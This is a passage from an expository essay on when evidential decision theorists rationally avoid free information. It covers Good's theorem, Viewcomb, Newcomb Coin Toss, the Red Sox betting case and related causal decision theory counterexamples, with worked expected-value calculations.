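# When evidential decision theorists avoid information

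## Evidential decision theory and what it means to avoid information

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a theory of rational choice on which one should choose the act with the best expected outcome, calculated using probabilities conditional on the act. Roughly, one should do whatever one would be gladdest to learn that one had done. Under its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act that one expects to cause the best outcome, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. The two rules usually lead to the same choice. A student who revises for an exam makes passing more likely and also gains good evidence that she will pass, so she should revise on either theory.

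The theories differ when an act is evidence for something it does not help cause. In some of those cases, a follower of EDT will refuse free information, or even pay to avoid it. This is surprising because you can always ignore what you learn, and I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information is harmless under standard assumptions. But an EDT agent who declines to look need not be squeamish or confused. She expects things to go worse if she looks, which under EDT is sufficient reason not to.

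### Two rules for choosing

Both theories rank acts by expected utility. The agent lists the ways the world might be, rates how good the act's outcome would be in each, and takes an average that gives more weight to the likelier ones. The disagreement is over the weights. Write S₁, S₂ and so on for the possible states of the world, exactly one of which obtains, and U(A & S₁) for how good things are if the agent does A in state S₁. An EDT agent computes

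EU(A) = P(S₁ | A) × U(A & S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × U(A & S₂) + …

Here P(S₁ | A) is the probability of the state given the act, which is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of the act. The classic exposition is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

CDT comes in several versions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets side by side. The one that David Lewis published in 1981 is the easiest to compare with Jeffrey's:

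EU(A) = P(K₁) × U(A & K₁) + P(K₂) × U(A & K₂) + …

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. Lewis's formula weights each hypothesis by her unconditional probability for it, so the weights are the same for every act, whereas in Jeffrey's formula they can vary with the act.

Newcomb's problem is the standard case for telling the theories apart. The physicist William Newcomb invented it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and left it empty if the forecast was that she would take both.

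| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever way people choose, and that utility is just money. By EDT, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. So the EDT agent takes one box. As Isaacs and Levinstein put it in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, she does so because it is strong evidence that she will get the million. With these payoffs, she would take one box as long as the predictor was more than 50.05% reliable.

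A CDT agent reasons that the money is either already in the box or it isn't. Let p be her probability that it is. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is. Philosophers have argued about the case for more than fifty years without settling it. One-boxers point out that people who take one box end up rich. Two-boxers reply, with a comparison from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but that this is no reason to buy the more expensive ticket.

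### Correlated agents and perceived influence

The two theories also disagree without a superhuman predictor when two people think alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob are suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Confessing is better for Alice whatever Bob does, so a CDT agent confesses.

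Now suppose Alice knows that Bob is a lot like her, and is 80% confident that he will choose whatever she chooses. If each year in prison counts as −1, then by EDT silence is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4 and confessing is worth 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4, so Alice stays silent. She knows she can't affect Bob's choice, but her silence is evidence that he will stay silent too.

Alice and Bob are correlated agents: their choices are evidence about one another because they decide in similar ways, without causal contact. How strong is the evidence? Lukas Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, an essay that supplies much of the vocabulary for this subject, measures it by a difference between two probabilities:

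d(B|A) = P(B takes the analogous act | A takes the act) − P(B takes the analogous act | A takes the alternative)

Both probabilities are A's own. In the prison case, Alice gives Bob's silence a probability of 0.8 if she is silent and 0.2 if she confesses, so her perceived influence on Bob is d(B|A) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The word "influence" is slightly loose, since her choice has no causal effect on his, but it describes how she uses the number when deliberating. If it is zero, her choice is no evidence about his, and if it is one, she is certain that he will choose as she does.

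Alice's perceived influence over Bob's choice can differ from his over hers. If Bob already has good evidence about what Alice did, his choice adds little to what he knows about hers, but her choice may still be strong evidence for her about his.

The measure is useful when the stakes are simple amounts of money. In *Asymmetric ECL* (evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that agents with no contact can benefit one another through correlated choices alone), Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. If Alice thinks Bob is 50 percentage points more likely to pay if she pays than if she doesn't, she expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by paying. Only this gap matters, not how generous Bob is in general, so the result is the same whether his chance of paying rises from 10% to 60% or from 40% to 90%. With these stakes, the gap has to exceed one third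 for Alice to gain by paying, and anything she learns that moves it from one side of one third to the other will change what she does.

### Learning, and the agent who acts on it

On the usual account, people update on evidence by conditionalizing, which means that their new probability for any claim is their old probability for that claim given the evidence. Suppose a gambler thinks that two horses, A and B, are equally likely to win tomorrow, but that A's chance is three quarters if it rains and B's is three quarters if the sun shines. If she then sees an accurate forecast of rain, her probability that A wins rises from one half to three quarters.

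Perceived influence consists of conditional probabilities, so updating can change it too. The term d(B|A, e) denotes A's perceived influence on B after A updates on evidence e. If Alice learns that Bob makes decisions very differently from her, her perceived influence on him may fall from 0.6 to almost zero, even though Bob himself has not changed.

An old medical example also shows that learning can reverse an EDT agent's choice. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, and a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, and the agent puts the probability of cancer at 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't. Under EDT, smoking has an expected value of −7 and abstaining −2, so she abstains, even though abstaining does nothing for her health. Defenders of EDT answer that a real person would notice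 whether she has the craving. Once she has noticed, smoking is no further evidence of the gene, so the probability of cancer is the same either way and smoking is better by 1. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the felt "tickle" of desire, and they dispute whether it rescues EDT in general. The example matters for information avoidance because it shows that learning a fact can change what an act is evidence for, and therefore the choice, even when the fact doesn't affect the outcomes or their causes.

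An agent usually decides to learn something before she learns it. Her successor is whoever makes her next decision. If Alice opens a letter at breakfast and answers it at noon, then Alice at noon is the successor of Alice at breakfast. A lawyer she sends in her place, or a program she writes, would also be a successor. When the successor is an ordinary later EDT agent, Finnveden assumes that she has the same values as her predecessor, faces a different set of options and knows strictly more. An EDT agent who could design her successor freely might well choose a different kind. The standard name for whatever she would choose is son-of-EDT, and it need not follow EDT.

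"The ordinary kind" here means updateful. An updateful agent chooses each act by her current beliefs, after conditioning on everything she has learned. An updateless agent follows the policy that looks best from her prior beliefs, whatever she has since learned. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits the idea of such theories to Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov. Suppose that Alice and Bob reason alike and each has an even chance of coming to power, and that whoever does could help the other a great deal at a modest sacrifice. Beforehand, "help the other if I am the one" looks like an excellent policy to both. Then Alice learns that she is the one. If she is updateful, she keeps what she has, because Bob now has nothing to offer her. If she is updateless, she still judges the policy by her prior beliefs, so she helps him.

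### What counts as avoiding information

On Finnveden's definition, an agent avoids information if she strictly prefers one act to another when the two have identical consequences, except that her successor has strictly less information after the act she prefers. This is narrower than skipping the news to avoid boredom or a bad mood. Suppose two equally long corridors lead to the same office, and one has a notice on the wall that bears on a decision Alice will make this afternoon. If she prefers the corridor without the notice, and would pay a cent to take it, she is avoiding information.

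The clause about identical consequences excludes cases where getting the information involves fees, wasted time or other inconveniences. "Consequences" here has to mean causal consequences. The two walks may still differ as evidence about what other people are doing, and such differences matter to an EDT agent. If "consequences" included everything that an act is evidence for, the definition would exclude some of the cases it is meant to cover.

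Even under this definition, some reasons for avoiding information have nothing to do with EDT. Finnveden sets aside the case of someone who doesn't want spoilers for a film, since she could avoid them under any decision theory. For her, the knowledge is itself a bad part of the outcome. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth also excludes such cases and refers readers to Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) for a detailed treatment of cases where learning changes the value of the outcomes.

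Aversion to risk is a less obvious reason to avoid information. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory on which a rational agent may give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, show how such an agent can prefer ignorance. She holds one of a hundred lottery tickets, without knowing which, and must choose between $1,000 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. With the degree of caution they use as their main example, the sure thing scores 1,000 and the gamble about 990, so she takes the sure thing. If she first learned that her ticket was from 1 to 11, the gamble would score about 1,650 and she would switch to it. If she learned that it was from 12 to 100, both options would pay $1,000. Finding out would therefore give her the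 same payoffs as taking the gamble, which she ranks below the sure thing, so she prefers not to find out.

A person may also doubt that she will handle the information properly. Neth imagines a charming stranger at the racetrack who offers an opinion about the horses. She could listen and then ignore him, but she may not be sure that she would. Neth argues that someone who gives some probability to updating wrongly can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information, even if she would in fact have updated perfectly.

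None of this depends on the difference between evidence and causes. The avoidance peculiar to EDT occurs even in an agent who has no distaste for knowledge, is neutral about risk and is certain that she will conditionalize. In her case, a different assumption of Good's proof fails, namely that her acts carry no information about the state of the world.

### Three reasons peculiar to evidential reasoning

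Finnveden sorts the reasons why an updateful EDT agent, Alice, might avoid information into three:

1. The new information will lead her successor, or correlated agents who share her values, to make decisions that serve those values less well.
2. If correlated agents with different values make the analogous decision to look, they will go on to make decisions that serve her values less well.
3. Her decision to look is evidence that observers will see people like her looking in situations like this, and the observers will respond by doing something worse for her values.

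This classification is informal. Finnveden knows of one plausible story for the first item and three for the item about correlated agents with different values, but he does not prove that there are no others. He gives no story for the item about observers. The first item is the strangest of the three, because in it a successor who shares Alice's values and knows more than she does serves those values worse. According to Finnveden, this can happen because new evidence may change whom the successor is correlated with, and so give her reasons to benefit people whom Alice had no reason to benefit.

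The item about observers is the least exotic because one version of it doesn't involve correlation. If a rival is watching Alice and will punish her for looking, a CDT agent in her place would also choose not to look. On a strict reading, that case falls outside the definition, since looking and not looking then have different consequences. In the EDT version, nobody needs to be watching Alice. Her looking is merely evidence that others like her also look, in front of people who will react.

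Much of Finnveden's analysis sets observers aside by making what he calls the "no prediction" assumption. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Alice might expect her cooperation to correlate with Bob's for two reasons. She may think that Bob is similar to her, so that her cooperating is evidence that the same considerations will move him. Or she may think that Bob can predict or observe her, and will cooperate because he infers that she does. The assumption allows only the first kind of correlation. More precisely, for anything Bob might observe, other than his own choice and its causal effects, Alice must assign the same probability to his observing it whichever act she supposes she performs. Finnveden adds that similarity of reasoning is the only source of correlation, so no agent starts out with an unexplained belief that her choices are correlated with someone else's.

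Finnveden concedes that the name is slightly misleading, because the assumption rules out observation as well as prediction, along with any other clue about an agent's act that might reach someone else. This is a strong assumption, since people who deal with one another usually have some idea of what the other will do, and Finnveden suspects that his conclusions would need many more caveats without it. But it isolates the effects of similarity. It excludes observers who react to Alice's looking, or to the looking of people like her, and leaves only the conduct of successors and correlated agents. It also excludes Newcomb's problem, where the predictor filled the box in response to a forecast of the choice the agent is about to make.

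## Good's theorem and paying not to look in Newcomb's problem

The simplest case in which an EDT agent pays to avoid information is a version of Newcomb's problem where she may look inside the opaque box before choosing. It is also the easiest case for seeing where Good's theorem fails for EDT agents. The theorem seems to guarantee that nobody who maximizes expected utility would pay not to look. EDT agents maximize expected utility in Jeffrey's sense, so Good's proof must contain a step that doesn't hold for them.

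### Why free evidence is usually harmless

The gambler from the earlier example gives horse A an even chance of beating horse B tomorrow, but a three-quarters chance if it rains and a one-quarter chance if the sun shines. She thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely. Suppose she can either keep her money or take a bet that wins her $1 if A wins and costs her $2 if A loses. This simplifies an example from Neth, in which she can also bet on B.

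If she decides now, the bet is worth 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.50, so she keeps her money. Suppose she first reads a free and accurate weather forecast. If the forecast is rain, the bet is worth 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $2 = $0.25, and she takes it. If the forecast is sun, the bet is worth −$1.25, and she keeps her money. Reading the forecast first is therefore worth 0.5 × $0.25 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.125, more than the $0 she gets by deciding now.

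Good's proof shows that this was no accident. Write e₁ and e₂ for the two possible signals, and EU(a | e₁) for the expected utility of act a once the agent has learned e₁. If she chooses now, she gets the value of whichever act does best on average across the signals:

Deciding now = the largest, over the acts a, of P(e₁) × EU(a | e₁) + P(e₂) × EU(a | e₂)

If she looks first, she can pick the best act for each signal separately:

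Deciding after looking = P(e₁) × (largest EU(a | e₁)) + P(e₂) × (largest EU(a | e₂))

The act that is best without looking will still be available after she looks. So whichever signal she gets, the best act at that point is at least as good as this one. When we average over the signals, weighted by their probabilities, looking is therefore at least as good as deciding now. It is strictly better unless a single act is best under both signals. The same argument works with more than two acts or signals.

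The idea is older than Good's paper. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990), notes that L. J. Savage proved a form of it in 1954, and that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Skyrms also points out that the proof assumes looking will not spoil the thing looked at. This assumption fails in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure. The agent must also be certain that she will conditionalize on what she sees and then choose the best act by her new beliefs. For example, a compulsive loser who updates perfectly but then picks the worst option has good reason to stay ignorant.

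The theorem holds for a fairly broad range of learning. Building on work by Paul Graves, Skyrms shows that it applies even when experience shifts the agent's probabilities without making her certain of anything new, as a glimpse in bad light might. Roughly, she only has to regard the change as an improvement, so that her present probabilities equal her expectation of her later ones. EDT agents can meet this condition, but the theorem can still fail for them because of how they calculate expected utility.

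### The step that fails under EDT

Good worked within Savage's theory, where the weight on each state is its plain probability, whatever the agent does. In Jeffrey's theory the weights are probabilities conditional on the act. So for an EDT agent who decides without looking, the value of an act is

EU(a) = P(e₁ | a) × EU(a | e₁) + P(e₂ | a) × EU(a | e₂)

The proof compares an act with its alternatives after each signal, then weights both sides of each comparison by the same probability, P(e₁) or P(e₂). An EDT agent can't do this if her act is evidence about the signal, because the signals' probabilities then depend on the act. One act may be worse than another after every possible signal and still be better on average, because doing it makes the good signal more likely. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox.

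A blog post, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, works out conditions under which the proof does go through for EDT. One is that, for every signal e and every act a,

P(e | she doesn't look and does a) = P(e | she looks)

The other condition is that, for any act and signal, each outcome must be equally likely whether or not she looked. When both conditions hold, free evidence is as harmless to an EDT agent as to anyone else, so EDT agents are not averse to information in general. The gambler at the racetrack, for example, can safely read the forecast under any decision theory, because betting on A is not evidence about tomorrow's weather.

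In Newcomb's problem the condition on the signals fails. The box is unlikely to be empty given that the agent takes one box without looking, but likely to be empty given that she looks, because if she looks she will take both boxes. The post also shows that applying Good's formula here anyway can be badly misleading. An agent who is sure that she will refuse to look and take one box is almost sure that the box contains the million. If she uses this probability in the formula, looking and then taking both boxes appears to be worth nearly $1,001,000. That is clearly wrong, since an agent who is going to look and take both boxes should expect to find the box empty.

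### Viewcomb

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells gives the name Viewcomb to a version of the problem in which looking is free and not looking costs money. Everything else is as before, and the predictor has forecast only whether the agent will take one box or both. Isaacs and Levinstein's Optional Newcomb is closely related, but its predictor has also forecast whether the agent will look.

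An EDT agent who looks will take both boxes, because taking both gives her $1,000 more than taking one, whether she sees the million or an empty box. She knows this in advance, and taking both is evidence that the predictor foresaw it and left the box empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, looking is therefore worth only $101,000, the same as taking both boxes in the original problem. If she doesn't look, she will take one box, which is worth $900,000 before the fee. She should therefore be willing to pay any fee below the difference, $799,000, not to look. Even if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, she would still pay up to $199,000.

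Skyrms tells much the same story, with an experimenter who offers a peek under the opaque box, and he traces the failure of Good's theorem in Jeffrey's system to Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz's *Applying the Jeffrey Decision Model to Rational Betting and Information Acquisition* (1980). His experimenter adds that the predictions stay accurate for people who have the option of peeking. The story needs this detail because, if the predictor's record came entirely from people who couldn't look, the agent would have little reason to treat her taking both boxes after a peek as evidence that the opaque box was empty.

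An agent may fear a successor who has the same values and knows more, because the successor will have no reason to take one box. The agent's only reason to do so is that it is evidence that the box contains the million, and looking inside removes that reason. Before she looks, she gives the million a probability of 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both. That gap of 80 percentage points is worth $800,000 to her, far more than the $1,000 she leaves behind. Once she has seen inside, the gap is zero, because her choice can't be evidence about contents she already knows.

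Suppose an informant has a 99% chance of describing the box correctly, whatever it contains. If he says it is full, the agent gives the million a probability of 99.9% if she takes one box and 91.7% if she takes both. That gap of about 8 points is worth some $82,000, so she takes one box. The gap is just as large if he says the box is empty, so she takes one box either way and has no reason to pay him to keep quiet. If he were right 99.99% of the time, however, the gap would be worth less than $1,000, and she would take both boxes whatever he said. She would then pay up to $799,000 not to hear him. She would pay because his evidence is strong enough to change her choice, not because the news might be bad, since bad news from the 99% informant is almost as bad.

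David Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT agents can be ostriches, but they base their case on an example called Torture, in which no later decision is at stake and the agent pays only for better news. In the example here, by contrast, the agent pays to prevent a later choice that she now thinks is a mistake.

Viewcomb also doesn't show EDT agents losing out to CDT agents. A CDT agent looks inside for free, takes both boxes whatever she sees, and averages $101,000. An EDT agent who pays $1 not to look averages $899,999. The agents who do best look for free and then take one box whatever they see. Wells calls their theory "the insane theory" and thinks everyone agrees that it is wrong to walk away with an empty box when there is $1,000 beside it. But *Why ain'cha rich?* points out that followers of functional decision theory, who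 ask what would follow if their decision procedure gave one output or another, take one box even when both boxes are transparent.

### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells designed Newcomb Coin Toss to be a case in which EDT agents end up poorer by paying to avoid information, and in which nobody can object that the predictor favours one sort of person over another.

A fair coin decides what goes into a box: a check for $6,000 if it lands heads, an invoice for $4,000 if it lands tails. The agent must take the box. She can have it for free, or she can pay $3,000 for it. Without further details this is hardly a problem at all, since paying simply throws away $3,000. But once the coin has settled the contents, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay for the box, and then sets a light according to both the contents and the forecast:

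| | Predictor expects her to buy | Predictor expects her to take it free |
|---|---|---|
| Box holds the check | Second fair coin sets the light | Light on |
| Box holds the invoice | Light off | Second fair coin sets the light |

Before deciding about the box, the agent can either look at the light for free or pay $2,000 not to look. Wells calls the EDT agent Eva and the CDT agent Casey. Both are "reflective", which means that when they choose whether to look, they expect to follow their own theory when they decide about the box. To keep the numbers simple, let the predictor be perfect.

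*Eva sees that the light is on.* If she buys, the predictor expected her to, and the lit bulb then means that the box holds the check. So buying is worth $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the predictor expected that, and the bulb is lit whenever the box holds the check and half the time when it holds the invoice. The chance of the check is then two thirds, and taking the box for free is worth ⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000 = $2,667, so she buys.

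*Eva sees that the light is off.* If she takes the box for free, it must hold the invoice, and she loses $4,000. If she buys, the chance of the check is one third, and the expected value of buying is ⅓ × $3,000 − ⅔ × $7,000 = −$3,667. She buys again because this expected loss is smaller.

So Eva will pay $3,000 for the box whatever she sees. Before looking, this seems to her a terrible idea. The contents came from a fair coin and her choice is no evidence about them, so buying is worth 0.5 × $3,000 − 0.5 × $7,000 = −$2,000, and taking the box for free is worth 0.5 × $6,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,000. The two sets of figures look inconsistent until one adds the chances of the light:

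| | Chance that light is on | Value if on | Chance that light is off | Value if off | Value before looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | 25% | $3,000 | 75% | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| Take it free | 75% | $2,667 | 25% | −$4,000 | $1,000 |

Buying is better by $333 if the light is on and by $333 if it is off, yet it is worse by $3,000 overall. This would be impossible, and Good's proof would hold, if the light were equally likely to be on whether she bought the box or took it for free. But the light is three times as likely to be off as on if she buys, and three times as likely to be on as off if she takes the box for free. These probabilities count against buying at the first stage, but they no longer matter to her once she has seen whether the light is on.

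At the first stage, Eva therefore expects to lose $2,000 if she looks, because she will then buy. If she pays the $2,000 fee not to look, she will take the box for free and expects to lose $1,000, including the fee, so she pays. Over many rounds, she gains $4,000 half the time and loses $6,000 the other half.

The contents of the box don't depend on what Casey does now, so taking it for free leaves her $3,000 better off than buying it, whether the light is on or off. She looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

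Wells confirms the result for a predictor who is right 99% of the time. When the light is on, his appendix gives $2,900 for buying the box and $2,700 for taking it free. When the light is off, it gives −$3,700 and −$3,900. These figures use rounded probabilities. Without rounding, the amounts are about $2,902 and $2,678 with the light on and −$3,678 and −$3,902 with it off, so buying still ranks higher, by about $224 in both cases. The first-stage values are still −$1,000 for paying the fee and −$2,000 for looking.

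The margin shrinks quickly, though, as the predictor becomes less reliable, and it disappears at a reliability of about 96.8%. Below that, Eva would take the box for free after looking, so she would have no reason to pay. In Viewcomb, by contrast, almost any predictor who beats chance is reliable enough. The high threshold is no great problem for Wells, since he could lower both the price of the box and the fee for not looking. With a price of $2,000 and a fee of $1,000, a predictor who was right 90% of the time would suffice.

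### Does Eva's poverty count against EDT?

One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "Why ain'cha rich?", and two-boxers answer that the predictor has rigged the game. Wells illustrates their answer with a case where an observer puts $1 million in the opaque box for anyone with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else takes both, the one-boxers will be richer on average. But a blue-eyed person who knows her own eye colour gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 in the other box. She is rich because of the opportunity she was given, and she would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes.

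Wells doesn't conclude that wealth never tells us anything about rationality. If two people repeatedly face the plain coin toss, without light or predictor, and one always pays $3,000 for a box he could have had for free, his poverty does show that he chooses badly. Wells thinks such comparisons are fair when people have equal opportunities, and that Newcomb Coin Toss meets this standard. His argument runs as follows:

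1. In Newcomb Coin Toss, reflective CDT agents are richer on average than reflective EDT agents.
2. The best explanation is that in this case CDT agents choose rationally and EDT agents don't.
3. So in this case CDT is right about what is rational, and EDT is wrong.

The arithmetic above supports the first premise, as long as Eva can't bind herself to look and then take the box for free. Wells supports the second premise by appealing to the fair coin, which settled what was in the box before the predictor acted, so Casey is no more likely than Eva to get the check. The predictor controls only the light, which Eva and Casey can each look at for free.

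In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has described any single decision problem in which his claim about equal opportunities is true. Ahmed derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. He also offers his own case, in which CDT agents have the same opportunities as EDT agents but end up worse off.

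The main point of the reply, explained in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024), is that Eva and Casey have different evidence about what will happen if they look, because Eva knows at the first stage that she will use EDT later and Casey knows that she will use CDT. If Eva looks, she will buy the box, with an expected loss of $2,000, whereas Casey will take it for free, with an expected gain of $1,000. So Casey would pay the fee too if she expected to become an EDT agent before the second stage, and Eva would look and keep her $2,000 if she could count on a CDT agent to make her second choice.

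An EDT agent can also defend her choice at the second stage, using the figures for a perfect predictor. Among people who see the light on, those who buy average $3,000 and those who don't average $2,667. Among people who see it off, buyers lose $333 less. Buyers do no worse at either point than others who have seen the same thing. Two-boxers will answer that any particular buyer would have had $3,000 more if she hadn't bought, which returns the argument to the original disagreement over Newcomb's problem.

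Weatherson isn't persuaded that Ahmed's complaint is fair. In the original problem, a two-boxer believes the box in front of her is empty, and a one-boxer believes hers is full. If different beliefs about one's own choices make a comparison of wealth unfair, then "Why ain'cha rich?" isn't a good argument against CDT. This seems right, but it helps CDT less than Wells hoped. One-boxers can't use that argument while dismissing Wells's version of it, but they could give up both.

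That is roughly what Weatherson wants them to do, and he supports his view with a case that doesn't depend on differences in belief about later choices. Chooser sees how a fair coin lands, but Demon doesn't. Chooser announces "Up" or "Down", and Demon, who has already predicted Chooser's strategy, guesses how the coin fell. With Weatherson's payoffs, an EDT agent says "Up" for heads and "Down" for tails, which tells Demon how the coin fell, and she averages 42. On the version of CDT that Dmitri Gallow defends, she should say "Up" both times. Demon then learns nothing and has to guess at random, and she averages 127. Most of the CDT agent's advantage comes from one payoff of 400, for heads when Demon guesses wrong. If that payoff were less than 60, the EDT agent would average more, though neither agent would have any reason to choose differently. Weatherson concludes that average wealth is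 a poor guide to which theory is right, and he says explicitly that he is not arguing against EDT.

In *Frankfurt Cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) challenges the two-boxers' appeal to opportunities. In a Frankfurt case, named after Harry Frankfurt, someone does a thing of his own accord while a bystander stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Many people think the bystander leaves him without an alternative. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this can't also use the opportunity defence in Newcomb's problem.

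Even if the argument from wealth fails, Newcomb Coin Toss reveals an awkward feature of EDT. Eva can predict what she will do if she looks, thinks it would be a mistake, and pays not to look so that she won't do it. Yet if she looked, her later self would have the same values and better information, and would reason without error.

### A bet on the Red Sox

Frank Arntzenius had already raised a similar worry in *No Regrets* (2007). He argued that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions, and that standard EDT, unlike standard CDT, violates this principle. The 2008 version of the paper also includes a case in which EDT agents seem to be the ones who end up poor.

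In Wells's account of the case, the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, an agent has to bet on one of the teams. Backing the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and backing the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. Under EDT, the Red Sox are the better bet whichever she is told, since she would win $2 instead of $1 or lose $1 instead of $2. So an EDT agent always backs the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average, while someone who always backed the Yankees would gain 70 cents.

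Arif Ahmed and Huw Price replied in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012) that Arntzenius's argument mixes two points of view, and Wells accepts their reply. Before the predictor speaks, backing the Red Sox does look like a losing policy, but EDT recommends against it then. After he speaks, EDT recommends backing the Red Sox, but Red Sox backers no longer do worse. Among people who have learned that they will win, Red Sox backers get $2 and Yankees backers get $1. Among those who have learned that they will lose, Red Sox backers again do better by $1.

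Wells then tries to repair the argument by letting the agent pay a small fee to silence the predictor for the whole series. Eva pays, because she would rather spend the season backing the Yankees. But Casey pays too, because she can't expect to back the Yankees every time if she listens. Suppose she has learned that she will lose her bet. If she is confident that she will back the Yankees, she must be equally confident that they will lose, and then under CDT she should back the Red Sox. Wells therefore needed the light and the coin, which ensure that CDT recommends the same choice whatever Casey believes about what she will choose.

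### Is CDT immune?

Casey's fee shows that information avoidance isn't confined to EDT. This may be surprising, because Good's proof failed for EDT due to unequal weights, and CDT gives each causal hypothesis the same weight whichever act the agent is considering. Skyrms even regards one leading version of CDT, due to Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, as a restatement of Savage's theory, the setting of Good's original theorem. In Viewcomb, a CDT agent wouldn't pay to avoid looking. If p is her probability that the million is there, she values the problem, before any fee, at p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 with or without a look.

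But even a CDT agent can learn something from the fact that she has looked. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes an agent who must choose between a black box and a white one, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected her to look, there is $1 in the black box and nothing in the white. If he expected her not to look, there is $2 in the white box and nothing in the black. At the start she thinks each prediction equally likely. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box, which she now values at 0.5 × $2 = $1. If she does look, she will become confident that the predictor expected it and take the black box, which she now values at 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. She therefore prefers not to look, not because of anything she might learn about the weather, but because looking is itself evidence about what is in the boxes and she would act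 on that evidence.

Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, showed that when an act that is merely a symptom might influence later choices, a CDT agent may prefer not to use CDT for those choices. If she knows that she will use it anyway, she may have reason under CDT to refuse free observations, and even to take one box in a version of Newcomb's problem. Maher also showed that if she can control her later choices, she never has reason under CDT to refuse a free observation. In the window case, she would look at the rain and take the white box regardless.

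In a stranger case from the same post, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes the agent would pick without any information, and has put $1 in that box. Someone who saw where the dollar went offers the agent a note naming the box, and she is 90% confident that the note is right. If she leaves it unread, she can expect the full $1, since the psychologist will have foreseen whichever box she picks. If she reads it, she will follow it and can expect $0.90. But while she is undecided, a CDT agent gives each box a 50% chance of holding the dollar, so she values taking either one at $0.50. Good's proof assumes that choosing without the note is worth the same as the best available act, which is false here because the first is worth $1 and the second $0.50. Skyrms argued that the theorem holds for CDT if the states are hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's acts. The post rejects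 this repair because of cases like these.

In *Epistemic utilities and decision theories*, Alexander Pruss (2025) describes a case in which a CDT agent avoids evidence that an EDT agent may seek, the reverse of the usual pattern. He imagines a person who can eat chocolate ice cream, vanilla or none, and who cares only about having accurate beliefs about her own tastes. Choosing chocolate is evidence that she leans towards chocolate, choosing vanilla is evidence that she doesn't, and choosing neither gives her no evidence.

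Suppose she is 50% confident that she leans towards chocolate, and would be 60% confident after choosing it. Her inaccuracy is the square of the distance between her confidence and the truth, so lower scores are better. If she eats nothing, her expected inaccuracy is 0.25. Under CDT, she evaluates choosing chocolate using her present 50% confidence and gets 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, which is worse. Under EDT, she uses the 60% confidence she would have after choosing it and gets 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, which is better. Pruss proves that the CDT result holds for either flavour and for every scoring rule on which one's present confidence has the best expected score, calculated using that same confidence. A CDT agent who cared only about accuracy would therefore never eat ice cream, whereas under EDT at least one flavour is always better than abstaining.

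Pruss warns at the start that his reasoning may be wrong. Even if it is right, his example doesn't contradict Good. Good was concerned with evidence as a means to better decisions, but the person in Pruss's example values accuracy for its own sake and has no further decision to make.

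## Successors who become correlated with strangers

In Viewcomb, looking removes an agent's predictor-based reason to take one box, so her later self serves her badly. A successor can also serve its predecessor badly by gaining a new reason, even without a predictor. Alice's own choices may give her no evidence about certain strangers, but her successor may learn something that leads it to decide the same way they do. It will then cooperate with them at the expense of things Alice cares about.

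### A cooperator or a defector

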